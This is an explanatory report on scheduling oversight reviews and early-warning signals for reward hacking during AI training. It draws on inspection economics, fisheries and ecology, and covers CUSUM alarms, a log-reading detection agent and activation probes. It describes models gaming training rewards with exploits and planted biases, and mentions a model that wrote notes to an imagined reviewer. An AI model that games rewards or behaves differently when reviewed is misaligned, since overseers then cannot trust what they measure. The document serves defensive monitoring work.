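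*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out when surprise inspections are better than scheduled ones. In its model, a regulator inspects a firm whose quality changes over time, partly at random and partly through effort that the regulator can't see. An inspection reveals the firm's current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. The regulator wants the firm to make its full effort at all times, and may also value the information for its own sake.

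If the regulator mainly wants to learn a firm's quality, the best policy is to inspect at regular intervals, because a second inspection soon after the first would reveal little. If it mainly wants to motivate effort, the best policy is random inspection at a constant rate, because firms that know the dates can do "window dressing" beforehand and slack off afterwards. When both matter, the best policy combines the two. Each firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length after an inspection, and then the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as a typical case for random inspections and aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours as one for regular inspections.

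Their model relies on reputation and leaves out fines. Under other arrangements, fixed dates can be better even when effort matters. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) model an agent who can report its own violations. The principal in this model gets the greatest possible compliance by inspecting on predictable dates and suspending inspections while the agent is reporting a problem.

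To anticipate a review date, an optimizer needs some clue to when the review will happen, a reason to care about the result, and the ability to change its behaviour in time. A school that knows the date of an audit meets all three conditions. A fishing fleet may know when a research vessel sails, but nothing the skippers do that week will put more fish in the vessel's trawl. But they can change what they write in their logbooks if they know which months the agency will check.

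A training algorithm normally meets none of the conditions. Developers can save a copy of the model at step 130 and examine its outputs separately. The algorithm has no access to their calendar, and the result of the review doesn't enter the reward. Fixed dates are therefore better, because developers find problems sooner for the same money.

If review prompts look different from training prompts, the policy may be able to recognize a review from its content. If bad results during reviews also lead to a penalty in training, the algorithm can reinforce good behaviour on those prompts alone. Random review dates wouldn't help, because the clue is in the prompt. Developers should draw review samples from ordinary training outputs instead. Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote notes to an imagined reviewer, which suggests that a model can adapt to the idea of a review without knowing any schedule.

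The people who work on the algorithm can also anticipate a review. If a team's standing depends on passing an audit at the end of each month, the team may put off risky changes until the day after. It therefore makes sense to audit the team on unannounced dates, even when fixed dates work well for reviewing the model.

Reviews at fixed intervals can miss hacks even when the reviews aren't anticipated. If a training run cycles through its problems every 26 steps, reviewing every 13 steps will only cover two points in the cycle, and could miss a hack that is common at other points. Shifting each review by a few random steps, or sampling from all the steps since the last review, avoids this.

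### Errors that distort the interval most

The safety rule is much more sensitive to estimation errors than the cost rule, especially when the lag takes up most of the window. With a window of 37.5 steps, a lag of 30 and two looks, T is 3.75. If the true window is 10 per cent shorter, T is half that.

Assuming linear growth is the easiest way to get the window wrong. In the fastest case measured in the CHERRL experiments, the odds of a hack doubled every seven steps. At that rate, a hack goes from 5 to 20 per cent of outputs in about 16 steps, less than half the 37.5 steps in the worked example. With a lag of 10 steps and two looks, the developers would have to review every two steps.

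Using an average window is also dangerous. In NAVAIR's example, three parts take 650, 700 and 920 hours to fail after a defect becomes detectable. Where safety is at stake, NAVAIR's manual bases the schedule on the shortest time, although most parts will then get more inspections than they need. The International Atomic Energy Agency also bases its inspection frequency on deadlines, using target detection times for each category of nuclear material, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

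Past reviews can help to check the estimate. NAVAIR calculates the window from the share of defects, E, that inspections caught before the part failed:

window = current interval × log(1 − E) ÷ log(1 − θ)

This version applies when the window is longer than the current interval. Suppose reviews happen every 20 steps, each has an 80 per cent chance of spotting an exploit, and together they have caught 96 per cent of exploits in time. The formula gives 40 steps. If the training run continues during repairs, these 40 steps are the part of the window available for reviews, W − L. The method needs a good record of the exploits that reviews missed, which many overseers won't have.

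A sample often contains less information than its size suggests, because reinforcement learning usually generates several outputs for each problem and a hack may work on only some problems. The figure of 0.81 for 32 outputs assumes independent draws. If the 32 outputs are instead four attempts at each of eight problems, and the hack appears every time on 5 per cent of problems and never on the rest, the probability of catching it is 1 − 0.95^8, or only 0.34. Taking one output from each of 32 problems would bring the probability back to 0.81.

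Repeated looks can fail together for a similar reason. Multiplying 0.19 by 0.19 makes sense if bad luck in sampling is the only reason to miss a hack. But the person or model examining the outputs may not recognize the hack, in which case the second look will miss it too. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a blind spot, no number of looks with the same method can bring the probability of a miss below 10 per cent. Shortening the interval doesn't reduce this error, but adding a checking method with different weaknesses can.

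## Choose warning signals that bring a review forward

A fixed schedule has to be frequent enough to catch the fastest exploit the overseer expects, so most reviews will find nothing. A warning signal is a number that is easy to record at every training step or every week and that tends to change when the proxy and the target diverge. If it crosses a threshold, the overseer reviews the proxy immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled date.

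A warning signal should bring reviews forward but never postpone them, because it detects only some kinds of exploitation. Catch rates of northern cod stayed high while the stock was collapsing, so an agency that put off its surveys until catch rates fell would have waited too long.

### Detection delay and false alarms

A low threshold catches an exploit sooner but causes more needless reviews. Engineers who monitor factory processes measure both effects with the average run length, the expected number of readings before an alarm. According to SAS, whose statistical software includes charts for this kind of monitoring, the average run length should be long while the process is normal and short after it shifts.

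If D is the detection delay, the time from when exploitation becomes detectable to the alarm, a correction arrives in time when

D + L ≤ W

where L is the lag and W the response window. The overseer should use a pessimistic value of D here, because an average hides the late alarms.

The obvious rule is to raise an alarm when a single reading is unusually high, such as three standard deviations above normal. That works for sudden jumps but is slow to detect a small, lasting rise. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive readings. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident, gives the rule as

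new total = max(0, old total + Z)

Z is the log of a ratio, the latest reading's likelihood if the change has happened divided by its likelihood if nothing has changed. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold h. The total can't fall below zero, so a long series of good readings can't push it so low that later bad ones are hidden.

Suppose the readings follow a bell curve, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds the normal average. To detect a rise of d standard deviations, the overseer adds z − d ÷ 2 at each step. (This is Z divided by d, which only changes the scale of the threshold.) For a rise of one standard deviation, the overseer adds z − 0.5.

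In a hypothetical training run, developers score a small sample of outputs at each step with both the training reward and an independent judge. In the early, clean part of the run, the reward exceeds the judge's score by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Step | Gap | z | z − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
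| 4 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

No reading is more than two standard deviations above normal, so the single-reading rule would have missed the change. The running total passes 4 at step 9 and 5 at step 10. It was last zero at step 3, which gives reviewers a first estimate of when the change began.

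As SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* notes, a threshold of 4 detects a small shift sooner than a threshold of 5 but gives more false alarms. For independent readings that follow a bell curve, the averages are:

| Rule | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One reading three standard deviations above normal | 741 | 44 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | About 335 | 8.4 |
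| CUSUM, threshold 5 | About 930 | 10.4 |

The choice between the thresholds depends partly on the cost of a review. If a needless review costs $100, false alarms cost 30 cents per step at a threshold of 4 and 11 cents at a threshold of 5, but the higher threshold detects an exploit two steps later. If exploits appear about once in 1,000 steps, the lower threshold saves money overall only when an undetected exploit does more than about $95 of damage per step. This calculation leaves out the risk that reviewers who see many false alarms will start to dismiss real ones.

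CUSUM works with counts too. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean outputs, and the developers want to know when the share of flagged outputs reaches 5 per cent. Each flagged output adds log(0.05 ÷ 0.01), or 1.61, to the total. Each unflagged one adds log(0.95 ÷ 0.99), or −0.04, so it takes about 39 of them to cancel one flag. With a threshold of h, at least e^h outputs will pass between false alarms on average. At 32 outputs a step, a threshold of 10.4 keeps false alarms at least 1,000 steps apart on average, and CUSUM detects the rise after about 250 outputs, or eight steps. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add 56 outputs to the delay, or less than two steps.

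These figures assume independent readings. In training, successive readings tend to resemble each other and the normal level may drift, so false alarms will be more common than the formulas predict. Developers should set the threshold by testing the rule on pilot runs they know to be clean.

Improving the measurement can help more than improving how readings are added up. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) counted how many tokens (words or parts of words) a language model produced after it started making things up and before the alarm. A CUSUM, which adds up evidence across tokens, took 41 tokens when it was based on a poorly fitting statistical model, while a better score for each token took 18 without any accumulation. Accumulating evidence accounted for only about a quarter of the final detector's improvement over a simple linear score.

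### Why fluctuations can grow before a tipping point

CUSUM detects a change that has already begun. Ecologists have looked for signals that appear before a system reaches a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it shifts to a different state and doesn't easily return. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down, in which the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears the threshold.

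A simple model shows how slower recovery becomes visible in data. Let x be the difference between a fish stock and its normal size, and suppose that

x next year = ρ × x this year + a random shock

If ρ is 0.5, the stock makes up half of any shortfall within a year. If ρ is 0.9, it makes up only a tenth. The number ρ is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one year's value and the next. If the shocks have variance s², the variance of the stock is

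s² ÷ (1 − ρ²)

As the autocorrelation ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows almost fourfold, from 1.33s² to 5.26s², even though the variance of the shocks, s², stays the same. The effects of one bad year haven't fully faded when the next arrives, so they accumulate. An overseer could therefore watch for rising autocorrelation and variance without knowing where the tipping point is.

The practical difficulty is getting enough data. With 20 annual readings and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, so even a large rise could be hard to distinguish from chance. *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem*, a study of the fish community that included northern cod, didn't test for rising variance because it had too few years of data from before the collapse.

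### When a warning still leaves time to act

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, asked whether such signals would appear early enough to be useful. They used a computer model of a fishery, which *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* describes. The modelled lake contains predatory fish and smaller fish that eat plankton. If people catch too many of the predators, the lake can shift to a state with few predators and many plankton-eaters. Biggs and her colleagues simulated different management actions at different distances from the threshold for this shift.

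They found that large rises in the indicators came only once the shift had begun, which was often too late to avert it. Whether managers could still avert it depended on how quickly they could change its cause. *Turning back from the brink*, a summary by Biggs's own institute, the Stockholm Resilience Centre, says that managers who could cut fishing rapidly could wait until the shift was under way, while those who had to restore shoreline habitat, which takes effect gradually, needed to start well before it.

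In the safety rule, a cause that changes slowly adds to the lag. An agency can close a fishery within weeks, but trees on a lakeshore may need decades to grow back. A better alarm can't make up for such a delay, so the overseer has to act on a precautionary limit before any indicator moves. Biggs and colleagues also recommend defining critical levels at which managers must act, because managers can't judge how close the threshold is from an increase in an indicator alone.

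In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the signals on a real lake. The lake initially held 39 adult largemouth bass and many small fish. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. The adult bass then produced nearly 1,300 young, which began to eat the small fish as they grew. By August 2010, the number of small fish had fallen to about the level in the neighbouring lake.

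Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, an indicator of algae, every five minutes. For each date, the researchers calculated the variance and the recovery rate from the previous 28 days of daily values. The variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and the recovery rate fell close to zero for several weeks in both years. These warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

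Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were ideal. They changed the lake slowly, measured it often and could rule out weather as the cause because the neighbouring lake had the same weather. Most fisheries have none of these advantages. The warnings also came while the food web was already changing, as in the fishery model. The experiment didn't test whether anyone could still have reversed the shift.

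*Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* reports a later experiment in which a team led by Michael Pace fertilized a lake until its indicators passed limits set in advance, then stopped adding nutrients. The University of Virginia, where Pace works, says that algae growth quickly declined, while a lake that the team kept fertilizing developed a large bloom. The warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom, which was enough time because the researchers could stop adding nutrients immediately. A lake polluted by farmland would be harder to protect because the soil can keep releasing nutrients for years.

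### How often the warnings fail

These experiments show that the signals can appear, but an overseer also needs to know how often they would appear by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, estimated this for three records. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, and simulated each model 500 times. They then compared a warning method that looked for a rising trend in variance with one that tested which model fitted the data better. The table gives the share of approaching crashes that each method detected with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent in stable cases.

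| Record | Data points | Rising variance | Model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

In two of the three records, rising variance did no better than chance. These results are also optimistic, because the simulated systems behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

Even with model comparison, the better method, most alarms can be false when few systems are near a crash. Suppose that one system in 20 is approaching a crash. With the simulated population's error rates, only 21 per cent of alarms from rising variance would be correct, and 39 per cent of those from model comparison. Such an alarm justifies a review, but it would be weak grounds for closing a fishery.

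Boettiger and Hastings list several kinds of sudden change for which theory doesn't predict these warnings. A large outside shock may push the system over the threshold, a chance fluctuation may carry it across, or the underlying conditions may change too quickly for a trend to show. Some gradual collapses also come without warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed with simple ecological models that the most common indicators may not respond at all. Conversely, Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified whole classes of systems that always show the warning signs although they have no tipping point.

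Field data are just as mixed. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* examined plankton in the Baltic Sea around an abrupt change in 1988. The variance of one species rose two years before the change but stayed within its historical range. The variance of another left its historical range only after the change. Autocorrelation fell, although the theory predicted a rise.

### Training runs and released models

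Developers can stop a training run at once and return to an earlier checkpoint, just as the researchers could shut off the nutrients. They can therefore wait for a clear signal, provided the run does no serious harm in the meantime. It could do such harm if the model has access to outside systems, because returning to a checkpoint can't undo what the model did there.

A released model is more like the lakeshore. Its developer may be able to withdraw it within days, but users' habits and other companies' products will have formed around it, and these change gradually. By the time complaints or usage figures show a clear problem, the remaining delay may be longer than the response window. Developers therefore need to act on weaker evidence after release than during training, and to decide before release which results would make them withdraw the model.

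An AI failure can be fast without being a tipping point. Critical slowing down requires a stable state that gradually loses its stability, and reward hacking doesn't usually start that way. Before the policy first samples a hack, there is nothing whose fluctuations could grow. This discovery happens by chance, like an outside shock. Once training rewards the hack, it starts spreading immediately, and the best warning is the number of hacked outputs. Ordinary overoptimization doesn't fit either, because the true score declines gradually instead of shifting suddenly between states.

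Two kinds of failure come closer:

- **Loss of variety.** The entropy of a policy measures how varied its choices are. As entropy falls, the policy tries fewer alternatives and has less chance to learn that one of them is better, so the loss can feed on itself. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide based on small training runs, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30.
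- **A hack that training has so far suppressed.** Suppose honest solutions earn more than a hack on easy problems but less on hard ones, and the problems gradually get harder. The hack's growth rate then passes from negative to positive. Shortly before that point, small outbreaks should take longer to die out, which is critical slowing down. This follows from the mathematics, but neither CHERRL nor SimHack tested it.

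Vision models provide some evidence that training can pass through tipping points. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) treats the appearance of new concepts in a network as a bifurcation, the mathematical term for such a change of state. When the researchers disturbed a healthy run by switching to very small batches of data, their indicator differed from that of an undisturbed run after 25 batches, while the difference in training loss was still within the noise. However, the early difference was associated with better performance later, so the indicator detected a change but did not show whether it was harmful.

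After release, growing reliance on a model could also have a tipping point. If people stop practising a skill because the model does it for them, they become less able to notice the model's mistakes, and so lose a reason to rely on it less. Rising variance would be a poor warning sign of this, because a product changes with every update and few companies have a group of users without the model to compare against. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* gives another reason for caution, as it found that variability rose before financial crashes but the other signs of an approaching tipping point were missing.

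### Signals to record during training

For most training runs, direct signs of exploitation are more useful than general signs of instability. The most direct is the gap between the proxy and an independent score. In CHERRL, the environment with planted biases, Wang and colleagues used thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 for the average gap, or 16 to 24 per cent of the largest possible bonus from a bias. They averaged the gap over five steps, including the two after the step being checked, so the same rule would run two steps late in live use. Without an independent score, developers can miss a long decline. Verma reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

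In an ordinary training run, the independent score has to come from a second judge or a set of human ratings. Developers should keep the sampling method constant, because harder prompts can widen the gap between the reward model's score and the independent score without any exploitation. The gap will stay misleadingly small if the judge shares the reward model's weaknesses.

A second signal is the share of high-scoring outputs that use one shortcut. Wang and colleagues looked only at outputs that scored at least 0.99, required at least 20 of them at a step, and used thresholds from 15 to 30 per cent. Small samples can cause false alarms. If 5 per cent of clean high-scoring outputs contain the pattern, a sample of 20 will reach the 15 per cent threshold by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Averaging over several steps or using a CUSUM reduces these false alarms.

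People can recognize a shortcut reliably once they know what to look for. Five of the researchers independently labelled 120 responses without knowing which part of the run each came from. They marked the shortcut in each response as absent, weak or stable. All five agreed on 85 responses, and only one response received both "absent" and "stable" labels. Finding an unknown shortcut takes more work. Developers can compare high-scoring outputs from early and late in the run and list the phrases, lengths and layouts that have become more common.

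A sudden jump in reward is the easiest signal to collect, since the training software already records reward. However, real progress can also cause a jump, and slow exploits don't produce one. At the growth rates measured in CHERRL, the wording bias on HealthBench would add about 0.2 to the average reward in 18 steps, which is easy to see. The format bias would add only 0.05 in 140 steps, which may be indistinguishable from noise. When a jump occurs, reviewers should start with the outputs whose scores rose the most.

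Changes in a model's weights may offer another signal. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the main direction of change at checkpoint 20 with that at checkpoint 80, in a clean run and a hacking run. Similarity averaged about 0.8 in the clean run and was roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run in nearly all parts of the model. Developers would need clean runs of the same kind to know what is normal, and a comparison that waits for checkpoint 80 could come after an early hack has spread.

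### An agent that reads training logs

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, to look for the shortcut. It reads a copy of the training log that contains each step's prompts, outputs and overall scores, along with the grading criteria. It can't see the clean score or the planted bonus. The agent first compares outputs from early and late in the run and forms a hypothesis about the shortcut. It then measures how common that shortcut is at steps in between, and narrows the search to the point where use begins to rise.

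| Task and planted bias | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, wording | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| VerInstruct, wording | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The best version of the agent found hacking in all six runs. Its errors in dating the onset total 120 steps, and 82 of those come from the format bias, which spread so gradually that its onset is uncertain. If any date within the reference range counts as correct, the total error is 11 steps. General-purpose coding agents given the same log also found hacking in every run, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. One dated an onset 302 steps too early.

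Simpler monitors did much worse. They examined three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. They missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the reward as well didn't help. A polite closing sentence becomes suspicious only when it spreads to most of the high-scoring answers. The agent's advantage seems to come from comparing outputs over time, because an earlier trial version that looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints dated one onset of hacking at step 631 instead of 116.

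The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than at explaining it. For example, it described the tone bias as padding with commentary. Reviewers should treat its explanation as a hypothesis and read the outputs before changing the reward.

These results probably overstate how well the agent would work as an alarm. It read complete logs, including hundreds of steps after some of the onsets, whereas a live monitor would have only the steps so far. All six runs also contained hacking, so the test could not measure false alarms. CHERRL produced two runs in which no hacking appeared, and testing the agent on those would have provided a first check for false alarms.

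The missing false-alarm rate matters because the agent is cheap enough to run often. One analysis cost about 5 cents, so running it every ten steps of a 500-step run would cost about $2.30. But if each analysis independently had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, 50 analyses would produce at least one 64 per cent of the time.

### Probes of internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. A probe is a small model that reads them and estimates whether a given behaviour is occurring. Developers usually train a probe on examples from a model that already shows the behaviour, so the probe comes too late to serve as a warning.

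Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a monitor in advance. They had a separate language model write solutions to programming problems, including some that used an exploit, some that considered one but rejected it, and some that never considered one. They fed these texts through OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which showed almost no reward hacking at that stage, and trained the monitor on the resulting activations. They then applied the unchanged monitor to a version of the model that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

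The monitor flagged every hacked response in a set of 553, with 14 false positives. Another language model found passages related to an exploit in ten of those 14, including one response that contained a decision to hack but ended before giving an answer. The monitor was also good at locating the hack within a response. It scored a randomly chosen hacking token higher than a randomly chosen ordinary token 99.5 per cent of the time. It outperformed two simpler probes trained on the same texts.

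This is strong evidence that a monitor can still work after a round of further training, but it comes from one model and from exploits the researchers knew beforehand. The synthetic examples described the kinds of hacks that later appeared. Such a probe is therefore a good warning signal for exploits developers can anticipate, and the gap between the proxy and an independent score may reveal others.

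Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used their monitor to guide training. Hacking stayed near zero even when they doubled the length of the run, and the model solved more problems honestly than it did after unguided training. But a signal can lose its value once developers train a model against it, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Developers who put one signal into the reward should keep another out of it, so that the trigger for the next review doesn't depend on a measure the model has been optimizing.

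## Slow the optimizer when review cannot keep up

An early alarm brings a review forward, but an earlier review isn't enough if the lag L is longer than the response window W. An overseer who can't shorten the lag has to lengthen the window by slowing the optimizer or limiting how far it can optimize the proxy.

The safety rule shows how much slower. If exploitation spreads s times more slowly per step, the window becomes sW, so m reviews at intervals of T steps will fit when

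s ≥ (mT + L) ÷ W

The developers in the earlier example had a window of 37.5 steps and a lag of 40. To fit in two reviews ten steps apart, they must slow the optimizer by a factor s of at least 60 ÷ 37.5, or 1.6. This usually slows useful learning too. If learning slows by the same factor, the overseer gains only time to intervene, because the policy will be just as exploitative at any given level of skill.

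Stopping the optimizer completely makes even a very long lag safe. For example, commercial catch limits were zero throughout the 12-year delay over North Pacific minke whales, as Brown and colleagues note in a correction to their list of delays.

### A simulation of delayed cuts

Brown and colleagues built their simulation to find out how long managers can put off a cut in fishing when a stock becomes less productive. The stock changes each year according to

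next year's stock = B + r × B × (1 − B ÷ K) − H

where B is the current stock, K is the largest stock the environment can support, r is the growth rate of a small population and H is the catch. In the main runs K is 20 and r starts at 0.5. The stock then grows fastest, by 2.5 units a year, when B is 10. Each run starts with a stock of 10 and a catch of 2.5, the maximum sustainable yield.

Every simulated year has four steps:

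1. The model draws r from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 50 years, the average of the curve falls by half, stays the same or rises by half.
2. Scientists estimate the stock by dividing the catch by fishing effort and an assumed catchability of 1. Random noise typically makes the estimate about 20 per cent too high or too low.
3. A fixed rule turns the estimate into a recommended catch. The recommendation is zero if the stock appears to be below 20 per cent of K and 2.5 if it appears to be above 50 per cent, and it rises in a straight line in between. At 35 per cent, for example, it is 1.25. The rule keeps using the original r, so it takes no account of the change in productivity.
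4. Managers make any recommended increase at once. They make a cut only after the recommendation has stayed below the current catch for a set number of years in a row.

A single high estimate restarts the count in the last step, so noise can make the delay longer than the set number of years. If the catch is at its maximum and the stock has fallen to 45 per cent of K, each year's estimate has a 30 per cent chance of being above 50 per cent and restarting the count.

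The researchers ran sets of 5,000 simulations with delays of 0 to 15 years, and counted a stock as collapsed if it fell below 5 per cent of K. When productivity declined, delays of less than five years had little effect on the total catch over 50 years, but a 15-year delay reduced it by about 40 per cent on average. When productivity rose, a 15-year delay reduced it by only 5 per cent. Delays also made catches more erratic, because managers who put off small cuts had to make large ones later.

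### Why a lower maximum catch worked best

Brown and colleagues then looked for ways to compensate for a delay that managers can't avoid. One was to lower the maximum catch until the risk of collapse was no more than 5 per cent. For delays of less than five years, this reduced the total catch by less than 5 per cent. For longer delays, it reduced the total catch by about 15 per cent if productivity was falling, and by 5 to 10 per cent if productivity was stable or rising.

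Even when scientists updated their estimate of r every year, long delays required a sacrifice of about 10 per cent. If productivity was rising, the updates increased the sacrifice, because they raised the catch limits and made later delays more dangerous.

Raising the threshold below which all fishing stops had almost no effect. Raising the upper threshold, below which cuts begin, did reduce the risk of collapse, though less so when measurements were noisy. A threshold protects the stock only if managers notice that the stock has fallen below it. At the highest noise level tested, a stock at 15 per cent of K has a 28 per cent chance of appearing to be above the 20 per cent threshold in any given year. Even when the measurement is correct, managers act on it only after the delay. A maximum catch, by contrast, applies every year regardless of the measurements.

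This result assumes that the fleet obeys the limit exactly. The advantage would shrink if boats exceeded their quotas, as some did in the northern cod fishery.

### Fast-growing and slow-growing species

Biologists disagree about which species suffer more from delay. In the simulation, fast-growing species collapsed more often, but *Contrasting Responses to Harvesting and Environmental Drivers* gives the conventional view that slow-growing species are more sensitive to fishing. Studies of real fisheries have also had mixed results. According to *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation*, two analyses of many fish populations suggest that species with fast growth and early maturity are likely to collapse, while other reviews find that slow-growing species are at greater risk.

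Starting conditions explain much of the disagreement. The simulated stocks all start with the largest catch they can sustain, which is 25 per cent of the stock each year if r is 0.5 but only 2.5 per cent if r is 0.05. If productivity suddenly halved and the catch stayed the same, the fast-growing stock would collapse in the seventh year and the slow-growing one after about 59 years, according to the population equation. A ten-year delay would therefore destroy the fast-growing stock but do little harm to the slow-growing one. When Brown and colleagues ran the model for 50 generations of each species instead of 50 years, the results were similar for both.

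If boats take the same share of both stocks, the slow-growing one is worse off. A catch of 10 per cent a year is well within what the fast-growing stock can sustain, but it is four times the share that gives the slow-growing stock its maximum sustainable yield. The slow-growing stock would also need about 44 years without fishing to recover from 10 per cent of K to 50 per cent, compared with about five for the fast-growing one. To judge whether a delay is dangerous, an overseer therefore needs to know both how hard the optimizer is already pushing and how quickly the system can change.

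### Limiting the share taken

A fixed catch takes a growing share of a shrinking fish stock. Taking a fixed share instead makes the catch fall along with the stock. The US National Academies list this as one of the two most common harvest strategies. In 1996, Carl Walters and Ana Parma showed that it works well under climate-driven changes in productivity.

The population equation shows how large the difference can be. In this table, r is 0.5 until productivity suddenly halves, and managers never change the rule.

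| Rule | Yearly catch before the change | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed catch of 2.5 | 2.5 | Collapse in year 7 |
| Fixed share of 25% | 2.5 | Collapse after about 70 years |
| Fixed catch of 2.1 | 2.1 | Collapse in year 13 |
| Fixed share of 15% | 2.1 | Stock settles at 40% of K |

A share of 25 per cent is still too high for the less productive stock, but the decline is slow enough that even a very late review can stop it. A share of 15 per cent needs no correction to prevent collapse, but it reduces the catch by 16 per cent in normal times. ICES's *Responsive harvest control rules and climate change* likewise reports that fisheries can often meet their objectives with a fixed fishing rate set cautiously below the one that gives the maximum yield. *Harvest strategies for climate-resilient fisheries* (Collie, Bell and colleagues, 2021) compared rules under a changing climate.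 Among rules that based the catch on stock size, those that never changed did only slightly worse than those that managers kept updating. Rules that ignored stock size did much worse.

It is hard to limit the catch to a share of the stock without knowing the stock's size. Canada's F0.1 rule for northern cod was meant to hold the catch to a fixed share, but it relied on an estimate of the stock. Limits on fishing days don't need that estimate, but they fail when catchability, the share of the stock caught per day of fishing, rises. In *Implementing Harvest Rate Objectives by Directly Monitoring Exploitation Rates* (2002), Steven Martell and Carl Walters propose measuring the share directly, for example with tagged fish.

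Suppose scientists tag 1,000 fish, and within a year boats return 150 tags. If crews report three quarters of the tags they find, boats caught 200 tagged fish, or 20 per cent. Suppose that the next year, boats with better sonar catch 25 per cent in the same number of fishing hours. The fishing mortality rate has risen from 0.22 to 0.29. Without knowing how many fish there are, managers can bring the share caught back to 20 per cent by cutting fishing hours by about 22 per cent.

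In Martell and Walters's simulations, intensive tagging, or more extensive tagging combined with yearly surveys, was more cost-effective and less risky than relying on yearly estimates of stock size. The weak point of tagging is the reporting rate. If crews in the example had reported only half their tags, the true share would have been 30 per cent.

### KL penalties and budgets

In AI training, a cap on the number of steps has the same weakness as a cap on fishing days, so KL divergence is a better quantity to limit. Developers can penalize the divergence, with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty, or cap its total for the run. They often combine the two by adjusting β during the run to keep the divergence near a chosen value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this practice.

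The policy that best satisfies the penalized objective follows the formula

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are correct, 5 per cent are hacks and 55 per cent are failures. A checker gives correct answers and hacks a reward of 1, and failures a reward of 0. If β is 0.5, each rewarded answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to a failure, and the shares become 76, 10 and 14 per cent. The share of hacks nearly doubles, but hacks still make up one in nine rewarded answers. A larger β would reduce the increase for hacks and correct answers equally.

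*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that this limit is general. Two versions of a task can differ only in whether a certain accepted answer is correct or a hack. The checker gives the same reward in both, so the training records are identical, and so is any penalty that developers calculate from them. No such penalty can guarantee fewer hacks without the risk of discouraging correct answers. That guarantee requires outside evidence, such as an audit of accepted answers.

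The penalty can also lower accuracy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication, with a checker that also accepted one planted wrong answer to each problem. When each problem had a different planted answer, training without a penalty made hacking rarer. The checker rejected any given wrong answer on most problems, and because all problems shared the same model weights, the model learned to avoid that answer generally. With β at 0.3, the penalty kept hacks at their original share of rewarded answers, and accuracy was 82.1 per cent instead of 97.8. A penalty that holds a model close to its starting point helps only if the model starts with a better mix of correct answers and hacks than training without the penalty would produce.

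Developers can reduce the drawback by starting with a strong penalty and loosening it. In a summarization experiment, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that this worked notably better than a fixed penalty, though not as well as periodically resetting the reference model.

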